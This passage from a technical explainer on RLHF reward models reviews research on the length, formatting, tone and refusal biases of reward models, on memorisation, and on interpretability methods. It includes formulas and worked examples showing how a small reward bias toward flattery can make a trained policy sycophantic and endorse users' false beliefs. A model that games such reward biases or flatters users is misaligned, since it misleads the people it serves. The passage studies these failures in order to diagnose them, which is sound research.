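| Valued for itself | The reader wanted the chemistry explained | The reader still picks the fuller answer when both are correct |
| Goes with quality | The correct explanation happened to need an extra sentence | Padding a wrong answer doesn't make a careful reader prefer it |
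| Artefact of collection | The better of two models also wrote longer answers | The advantage disappears when one model writes both answers |

If people value length, it belongs in the reward. If length only correlates with quality, it is a useful clue until the policy learns to write long answers that are no better. If the link between length and preference is an artefact, length predicts nothing outside the dataset. All three cases produce the same label, and as in the earlier example with correctness and length, the score head gives weight to whatever differs between the two responses. Even the padding test can fail, because a hurried annotator may mistake padding for thoroughness, and that mistake looks the same as a preference for long answers.

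Length was among the first of these features to get sustained attention, including from Singhal, Goyal and colleagues in *A Long Way to Go* (2024). *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites that work among several studies in which policies trained with a simple measure of surface features instead of a reward model were often almost as good. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained still show the length bias. One of their datasets was PRISM, in which people from 38 countries rated answers by 21 language models. Differences in length and complexity were a better predictor of the reward models' performance on unseen PRISM pairs than any other group of features except which models had written the responses.

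### Labelling the features in advance

Researchers can study what a reward model rewards by having a language model label every response for a list of features, then regressing the rewards on the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared two 435-million-parameter reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained on three other datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values that the training was meant to instil. The team calls the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoiler features.

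The regression is

reward of a text = α + Σ β_f · (1 if the text has feature f, otherwise 0) + error,

where α is the same for both texts in a pair and so absorbs the effect of the prompt. The coefficient β_f is the feature imprint, which estimates how many points of reward go with feature f when the other labelled features stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Read as Bradley–Terry gaps, the later figures predict that people would choose a harmless text over an otherwise similar harmful one 89% of the time, and an eloquent text over a clumsy one 69% of the time. So the training mostly had the intended effect, though the imprint of eloquence was still more than a third as large as that of harmlessness.

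A feature imprint can't show which of the three roles eloquence plays. If eloquent responses also tend to be better in some way that isn't on the list, the imprint for eloquence will include the effect of that difference. Revel and colleagues came closer to a causal test by having a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would newly get a pair wrong rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. Tone therefore affects the reward, but the effects are small.

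The 74% also means that the reward model disagreed with the annotators on 26% of the pairs in a dataset it had trained on. Some of those labels may be wrong. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the annotators 86% of the time when both reward models had agreed with them, but 34% of the time when both had disagreed. However, two language models can make the same mistakes about helpfulness, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of the pairs.

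### Finding features that nobody listed

Researchers who test a preset list of features can only confirm or rule out what they already suspected. Movva and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the data. They embed both responses in each pair with a separate sentence encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and subtract one embedding from the other. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct this difference, a list of 1,536 numbers, from 32 features, about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. The sign of a feature's value indicates which response has more of that feature.

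The features start without names, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the description only if the labels correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features keep their descriptions.

These steps don't use the annotators' choices. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two responses in a pair differ often enough for the dataset to teach something about them. If both responses are always polite, a reward model can't learn a preference about politeness, however many labels it is trained on. People contributing to PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the datasets measure different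 things. Responses to questions about abortion or religion differ in whether they engage with the question at all in PRISM, and in what they recommend in Community Alignment. This is probably because PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with diverse values.

The last step brings in the choices, with a logistic regression for each feature:

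P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps the effect of length from being counted as the effect of a feature such as bullet points. The next table gives some of the resulting changes in win rate, in percentage points. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website that compares chatbots, and the Reddit data come from upvotes on comments.

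| Dataset | Features that went with winning | Features that went with losing |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text: +19 | Refusing the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, on-topic answers: +36 | Paragraphs instead of bullet points: −48; environmental sustainability: −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Advice instead of a clarifying question: +7 | Uncertain or deflecting answers: −14; going along with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
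| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone: +9 | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic: −14 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language: +7 | – |

Formatting strongly affects preferences even when length is held constant, and some of that effect is a matter of individual taste. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Preferences varied more from person to person on this feature than on any other they tested.

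The result for sustainability looks like an artefact. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the team read the examples, the problem seemed to be that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A model told to offer diverse values will sometimes give advice about sustainability to people who didn't ask for it, and annotators reasonably mark it down. A reward model trained on those labels could then penalise the topic even when someone does ask about it.

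Refusals are a different problem, because LMArena's voters do seem to dislike them. The refusals with the highest values on this feature were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, and the other response was often unsafe. Annotators can therefore want a feature that a developer doesn't. HH-RLHF's annotators tend to prefer refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. A reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on LMArena data scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2%.

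Movva and colleagues measured how much of a dataset's content 32 features can capture. They compared a regression on those features with a regression on the full difference between the response embeddings, and with a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter reward model. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which response A won than to one in which response B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

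| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |

On LMArena, the features achieve 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, although the regression never sees the prompt. This suggests that the reward model may not be judging how well each response answers the question. However, the team had first removed questions with objectively correct answers, and correctness would presumably have counted for more with those included. On HH-RLHF the share is only 30%, so the features miss most of what the reward model learns from that dataset.

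Attempts to reproduce the method's features have had mixed results. On HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found similar features with a different random seed and with a different sentence encoder. Verhoeven and colleagues reimplemented the method using the hidden states of a small Llama model and had trouble reproducing the published features. Many of the features they found had almost identical descriptions, and switching to other embedding models didn't help. A feature description is best treated as a hypothesis to check against the pairs, as Movva and colleagues also recommend.

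### What does a reward model memorise?

A reward model can fit a training pair by applying a general rule or by memorising that particular pair. Verhoeven and colleagues separate the two with counterfactual memorisation, which they define for each preference pair as

average P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen beats rejected) when it isn't.

Suppose the reward models trained on a pair give the annotator's choice an average probability of 95%. If the models trained without the pair give that choice 93%, the pair's counterfactual memorisation, which is the difference between the two averages, is only 0.02. The pair follows a rule that the models learned from other data. If the models trained without the pair give that choice 40%, the difference is 0.55, and the models get the pair right only because they were trained on it.

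Estimating both averages requires training many reward models. The team drew 25 subsets of each dataset, keeping each user's pairs together, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They used PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000. The reward models had 1 billion parameters, and the team trained only a small set of added weights. They trained for three passes over the data to make the memorisation visible, although one pass gave the best results on held-out pairs. A developer who stops earlier should therefore see less memorisation.

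The team then measured 84 features of each response, including its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets record about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict the results for each pair from the differences between the two responses. The network explained between 33% and 63% of the variance, depending on the dataset and the quantity predicted. The team measured each feature's importance using Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. They acknowledge that this analysis shows only associations.

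After training, the reward models did better on training pairs where the user had rated the two responses further apart. On unseen pairs, the size of the rating difference hardly mattered except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because an ideal reward model would learn rules that cover the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones.

For PRISM, this is partly a product of the training method. The team used Llama 2's margin loss, which sets larger margins for pairs with larger rating differences and so pushes for larger reward gaps on those pairs. The pattern also appeared in the Community Alignment models, which were trained without a margin, so they provide better evidence. But users of that dataset only picked a favourite, so the team had to estimate the strength of preference from cases where several users judged the same responses. A pair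 held out for one user could therefore still be in the training data for another.

**The model that wrote the response.** In PRISM, nothing predicted memorisation better than which models had written the two responses. The reward models never received these models' names, but they evidently picked up on something in their writing styles, and they ranked the 21 models much as the users did. When a user preferred a response from one of the less popular models, the reward models predicted that preference poorly unless they had trained on the pair.

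Which model wrote a response is a reasonable clue to its quality, because some models write better answers. In reinforcement learning, every response comes from the same policy, so the clue is useless for judging quality and can only add a bonus for sounding like a model that PRISM's users liked.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Unlike the other users, nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no notable difference between the two groups in their English or choice of topics. They conclude that the reward models memorise which recruitment round users came from, based on their prompts and choices.

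That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Any group whose choices are unusual or noisy will be hard to predict when held out and easy to fit when included, whether or not the model can recognise its members. People in the second round made up 13% of the users, so the models learned their general rules mostly from everyone else. Either way, a reward model can be noticeably worse for people who were scarce in its training data.

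**Length and compliance.** The reward models relied too much on rules about length and compliance. In PRISM, length and complexity had an average importance of 0.36 for performance on unseen pairs but only 0.15 for performance on training pairs. The models scored the longer response higher by default, and training corrected this only for the individual pairs in which a user had chosen the shorter one. Verhoeven and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to describe the pairs with the highest counterfactual memorisation, and found that the chosen responses were brief, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised easily to pairs in which the user preferred the response that did as asked, but did much worse when the user preferred a refusal.

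This matters for reinforcement learning because none of the policy's responses are in the reward model's training data. The reward model may rank short, good answers correctly throughout that data and still reward length in everything the policy generates.

To test whether the findings depend on model size, the team repeated a smaller version of the experiment on a larger model with 3 billion parameters. Its results for individual pairs correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features ranked highest. The larger model memorised slightly more. Both models provide little evidence about reward models with tens of billions of parameters.

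### How does a small bias grow?

Suppose a reward model gives flattering responses slightly more reward than they deserve. The effect on the policy follows from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales. Let b be 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other. Under the best policy, the share of flattering responses is E[b·exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)], with both averages taken over the starting policy's responses. Subtracting the original share, E[b], gives

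change in share = Cov(b, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)].

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. The formula works for any behaviour, including writing long answers. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(βr) under the starting policy.

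For example, suppose 10% of the starting policy's responses are flattering and have a reward of 0.2, while all others have a reward of 0. A gap of 0.2 predicts that only 55% of people would prefer a flattering response to a non-flattering one.

| β | Share of flattering responses |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 86% |

Malik and colleagues used β = 20 in their training runs. At that setting, a preference barely above 50% would dominate what the policy writes if training reached the optimum and nothing else in the reward worked against it. But if the starting policy never flatters, the covariance is zero and there is no flattery to amplify.

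For small β, the change is approximately β·Cov(b, r), so only the difference between the average rewards matters. With a larger β, a few very high rewards can outweigh that average. Suppose 10% of responses are flattering, and nine in ten of these have a reward of −0.5 while the tenth has a reward of 1. All non-flattering responses have a reward of 0. Flattery is then worse than average, and at β = 1 its share falls to 8%. At β = 5 its share rises to 62%, nearly all of it from the flattering responses that the reward model overrates. The same reward model could therefore make a policy less sycophantic with mild training and more sycophantic with harder training.

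Best-of-n sampling similarly amplifies high-reward responses. It multiplies a response's probability by n·U^(n−1), where U is the share of the starting policy's responses whose reward is no higher than that response's (assuming no ties). With n = 16, the highest-reward response becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median about 1/2,000 as likely.

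### From annotators' choices to the reward

The formula takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues also work out when annotators' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when

average of ln[P/(1 − P)] > 0,

where P is the probability that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, and the average covers all such pairs.

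A type of response can win most comparisons and still get a lower reward on average. Suppose an agreeing response has a 60% chance of beating each of nine correcting responses, but only a 1% chance of beating a tenth, outstanding one. Annotators choose agreement 54% of the time overall. In log-odds, however, each of the nine narrow wins adds 0.41 and the one heavy loss subtracts 4.60, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward favours correction. Some excellent corrections in the data could therefore do much to offset a mild preference for agreement.

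Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user either added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average reward in 30–40% of prompts, so these reward models don't generally favour agreement, but they get a large minority of cases wrong.

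The team then used a reward model to choose the best of N responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the chosen responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the earlier scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Using reward scores to predict a reward model's choices is somewhat circular. But the earlier scores came from responses that a different model wrote to specification, so the test still confirms that a bias measured on artificial responses carries over to ordinary ones.

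### Do annotators reward agreement where it is wrong?

A preference for agreement is a problem only in some contexts, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in an audit of HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment. A language model graded 41,783 interactions in which the user made a claim. It judged whether the claim was valid and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

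The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
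| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and made up 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference is strongest where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't generally teach models to flatter. LMArena fits this conclusion less well, because the table's largest preference for agreement is with its users' invalid claims about moral and personal matters. The preference in LMArena was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high, at 16.3 points against 7.8, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

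Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to reward answers that repeat it. This explanation must be incomplete, since Community Alignment's annotators judge responses to their own prompts and show almost no preference for agreement. A proper test would have other people judge the same responses.

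A reward model can learn to favor agreement with false claims even when annotators tend to prefer disagreement in those cases. Suppose that 80% of the pairs involve a valid claim and that annotators choose the agreeing response in 60% of them. In the remaining 20% the claim is false, and they choose agreement 45% of the time. Agreement then wins 57% of the time overall, so a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from false ones gives it a bonus of 0.28 everywhere. The correct figure for false claims is −0.20. A policy trained on this reward learns to endorse false beliefs, even though the annotators chose sensibly.

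Whether this happens depends on how well the reward model's embeddings represent whether the user's claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility, but they audited only the labels and trained no reward models on them. Verhoeven and colleagues' results are slightly reassuring. Their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. If the models had learned to reward such acceptance by default, they should have done well on those pairs.

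AI judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with each of 20 rubrics, and again with a rubric for the opposite value. After 10 steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common with the original rubrics than with their opposites. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points, and the original rubric led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The team had selected values that seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random moved the policy in both directions.

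## Can we read what a reward model has learned from its internal representations?

Researchers found the biases described so far mostly by studying annotators' choices and reward models' scores. They have also looked for learned preferences inside the model, in its embeddings and the layers that produce them. This work can support three different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

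| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature can be decoded | A classifier predicts the feature from the embedding better than guessing would |
| The reward depends on the feature | Removing the feature from the model's computation changes the reward |
| Edits have predictable effects | Someone predicts how changing the feature will change the rewards of new texts, and turns out to be right |

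Decoding a feature from an embedding doesn't prove that the reward depends on it. In the invented embedding from earlier, the first entry stood for correctness and the second for length, and training on both pairs gave the head weights of (0.10, 0). We can still read a response's length from the second entry, but length no longer affects the reward because its weight is 0.

### Probing the embeddings

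To probe a reward model, researchers freeze it, compute embeddings for texts with known labels, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the embeddings. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six such tasks. The harmlessness labels come from the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from Nvidia's HelpSteer ratings. Each classifier is a single linear layer, trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 responses and tested on about 1,000. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per task, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version has three.

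The table gives some percentage accuracies on the easy version. The first row is for the General Preference Model, which scores responses with vectors.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Preference Model, 8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
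| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences, though none ranks high on all six dimensions. The last row of the main results suggests a less favourable reading. A 13-billion-parameter reward model with a different base has almost exactly the same six scores, but in a different order, perhaps because the columns were mixed up. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match to within 0.1 points on six tasks unless both probes gave every response the most common label. If they did, the last row shows the accuracy of always guessing that label. Apart from the model with the shuffled scores, no reward model in the main results beats that accuracy by more than 0.2 points on anything except harmlessness.

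Harmlessness, at least, can clearly be decoded from a reward model's internal representations. The Llama baseline already has about 70% of the General Preference Model's advantage over guessing, which fits the earlier finding that stored embeddings were enough for judging harmlessness. However, one sentence in the paper implies that the baselines also had some preference training, so the base model's own share is uncertain. The benchmark can't show which dimensions a reward model captures together, because each probe tests for one dimension on its own.

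Reward models that score higher on MRMBench tend to yield better policies. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and then used each to train a policy with PPO. For every dimension, accuracy on the benchmark's hard version had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's win rate. But more data and a larger base model could improve both probe accuracy and the policies, even if the reward depended on none of the probed dimensions.

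The team also used embeddings to decide which rewards to trust. For each dimension, they grouped labelled responses and averaged each group's embeddings into a centroid. During PPO, they discarded any response whose embedding was too far from every centroid. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached a 62.5% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

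A response's closeness to a harmlessness centroid doesn't show that its reward relies on harmlessness, although Huo and colleagues interpret it that way. The distance counts every direction in the embedding, including those to which the score head gives no weight. In a further test, one centroid per dimension worked nearly as well as two (63.0% against 63.5%), so the labels seem to matter little. The distance probably measures how unfamiliar a response is, and rewards for unfamiliar responses are less reliable. It is therefore useful as a warning that a reward may be unreliable, but it doesn't explain the reward.

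### Scores with names

A developer can also build the named dimensions into the model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model. The developers froze that model and fitted a linear layer to predict 19 attributes from its embedding. A small second network, the gating network, sets the weight of each attribute from the prompt alone, and the reward is

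r(x,y) = Σ g_i(x) · s_i(x,y),

where s_i is the score for attribute i and g_i its weight. Suppose a response scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for safety. If a maths question gives these attributes weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward is 0.74. If a question about medicines gives them 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.38. For any one prompt this is still an ordinary linear score head, since a weighted sum of linear scores is linear. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, so the named scores didn't stop it from being a good reward model.

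The reward depends on the 19 scores by design, but the score called "helpfulness" may not measure helpfulness. An informal forum analysis from 2026 measured how often each score was higher for the preferred response. Only one of the 19 scores reached 65% on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 did on RewardBench.

The poor result on HH-RLHF is weak evidence about the labels, because the analysis used the first 800 pairs. In the dataset's default order, these seem to be harmlessness comparisons, in which the more helpful answer should often be the rejected one. A fairer test used HelpSteer2's ratings to build pairs that differed by at least two grades on one attribute and by at most one grade on the others. The matching score ranked the higher-rated response first 95% of the time for verbosity and 86% for complexity, but only 65% to 67% for coherence, helpfulness and correctness. On the pairs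 that differed in helpfulness, several other scores did slightly better than the helpfulness score, although with 200 pairs this could be chance.

Some of the scores in the analysis may be mislabelled, because names such as "engagement" and "depth" aren't in ArmoRM's published list of attributes. The five attributes tested on HelpSteer2 are on the list, and their scores seem to track a text's surface features much better than its correctness.

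### Does a large contribution mean a large effect?

With a linear score head, it's possible to divide the reward exactly among the parts of the network. Apart from a normalisation step, the final hidden state is the starting vector h_0 plus the vectors c_j that the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to it, so

u·h = u·h_0 + Σ_j u·c_j.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether the parts with large contributions are the ones the reward depends on. Nadaf swapped the output of each of 64 parts between the chosen and the rejected response and measured the change in reward. The test covered ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, using one pair for helpfulness, one for correctness and one for safety on each model. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last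 layer's feed-forward part contributed the most, 5.6, but swapping it barely changed the reward, while swapping the first layer's feed-forward part changed it by 30.

Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network compensate when a late one changes. But nothing can compensate for the last layer, because only the normalisation and the score head come after it. That layer probably contributes about the same amount to both responses, so swapping makes no difference. The effect of 30 is also odd, because it is almost five times the average reward gap in the helpfulness pairs. The swap probably disrupted the computation instead of turning a good response into a bad one. Three pairs per model can't establish a general rule, but they show that a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect.

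Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and added multiples of them to the hidden states. Skywork's reward rose linearly for all six. Adding a direction close to a linear head has to produce a straight line, so this result doesn't count as a successful prediction. The slopes were between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and the score head, as expected from a dot product.

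It is also doubtful that the directions match their names. Adding the confidence direction or the hedging direction raised the reward, by 0.77 and 0.71 per unit respectively, even though confidence and hedging are near opposites. Perhaps both directions contain something else that Skywork rewards, such as fluent writing.

### Removing features from a preference model

Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders, like the one Movva and colleagues used on preference datasets, to a reward model's hidden state x. The encoder computes an activation z_i for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state as

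x ≈ b + Σ_i z_i d_i,

where each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and b is a constant vector. To remove a feature, one sets its activation to zero and runs the rest of the network.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a reward model. The model had about 7 billion parameters and had learned from HH-RLHF. Using an approximation that needed little compute, they picked the 300 features that seemed to affect the reward most, then removed these one at a time to measure the real effect. One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features were active on repeated text, web addresses, thanks, and admissions that the user was right.

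They then used the features to predict the rewards of new texts. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, as predicted. Removing four related features cancelled the whole increase for one wording of the answer but only part of it for another. Across several factual questions, admitting a mistake that the model hadn't made also raised the reward, and removing the features again cancelled only part of the increase. For features that were active on text about films and famous people, they couldn't write a text that changed the reward as expected.

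This is good evidence that the reward depended on these features, and reasonable evidence that some edits have predictable effects. The evidence covers only short texts, and the features came from the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps. At least one feature can be explained by the preference data. A commenter counted 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://", and 199 in which only the chosen one did. Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses and testing guesses could reveal the same quirks, but the authors hadn't made that comparison.

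### A score head on sparse features

Later methods use the features to compute the reward itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call theirs SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and a new score head on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is

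r = Σ_i w_i z_i.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the encoder has 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active for any response, so one can list every term that makes up a reward.

GPT-4o proposed a name for each feature after reading texts that activated it. Features with positive weights include "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", and features with negative weights include "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice". The paper's examples don't always fit these names. One text for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

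GPT-4o also rated how consistent each feature's examples were, but unlike Movva and colleagues' method, the procedure doesn't check whether a feature's name predicts which new texts will activate it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the features may not match human concepts. The lower layers also kept changing after the encoder was frozen, so a feature that was consistent in the original Llama may have become less so.

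To test editing, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with safe responses on one benchmark and multiplied its weight, w_i, by a constant, c. On RewardBench 2, this raised the rewards of the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed other rewards. The edit changes any response's reward by (c − 1)·w_i·z_i, where z_i is the feature's activation. The experiment therefore tested whether this one feature is active on new safe responses and mostly inactive elsewhere, and it was. A developer would also want to know how the edit affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and what a policy trained on the edited reward would do.

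SARM's accuracy compares well with that of ordinary reward models.

| Model | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3 billion parameters | 73.6 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM, random encoder | 68.4 |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 8B | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, Llama 8B | 66.5 |

Skywork's model is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same preference data. SARM leads it by 1.8 points, but by only 0.7 without the small Ties category. The model with the random encoder also scores 68.4, which is high given that its features mean nothing. Learned features clearly help within this design. Testing whether they beat an ordinary score head would require putting such a head on the same lower layers and training it in the same way.

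### Projecting onto feature directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and use autoencoders that others had trained for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They count how often each feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses, and keep the 128 features that most favour each side. The score head receives the dot products of the hidden state with the 256 feature directions, not the features' activations, so its inputs are generally nonzero even when the features are inactive. The head is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it has no single weight per feature to inspect.

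With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the accuracy on held-out pairs was as follows.

| Input to the score head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Full hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

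Random directions come within three points of the selected ones' accuracy on every dataset and do about as well as the sparse activations. The full hidden state does as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the features capture what people care about.

Liu and colleagues also report that SparseRM beats most fine-tuned reward models when trained on only about 1,000 labelled pairs, with less than 1% as many trainable parameters. When they used it to filter training pairs for DPO, the resulting policy scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% when they filtered with either an ordinary reward model or a head on the full hidden state. They argue that feature directions hold up better on text the policy writes. With about 1,000 test pairs, a 1.2-point difference is weak support for this, and a policy trained on pairs filtered with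 random directions would have been a useful control.

The paper names four of the ten top features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using labels from the online catalogue Neuronpedia: "concluding or summarizing statements", "negation or disagreement", "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Liu and colleagues see these as signs that the model judges whether statements are correct. But a correct answer to such a question often has to deny the misconception, so a feature for negation could separate right from wrong answers without any judgement of truth. SparseRM shows that preferences can be decoded from these directions, but it does not test whether someone can change a named feature and predict the new reward.

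### Correcting a preference model in words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) names the dimensions first, then finds a direction for each. A language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each option, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in a frozen sentence encoder that best predicts those comparisons. The preference model for each person uses only these directions. It has the same linear form and Bradley–Terry assumption as a reward model for RLHF, although it is not one itself.

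After each choice, people see a few plain statements about what the model infers from it, such as that they love emotional depth in films, and can remove or change them. Let x_t be the difference between the chosen and the rejected option on the named dimensions, θ the person's weights, and θ̄ the weights implied by their corrections. The model minimises

−Σ_t log σ(θ·x_t) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

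A larger μ pulls the weights closer to what the person said about themselves, and a larger λ pulls them towards zero.

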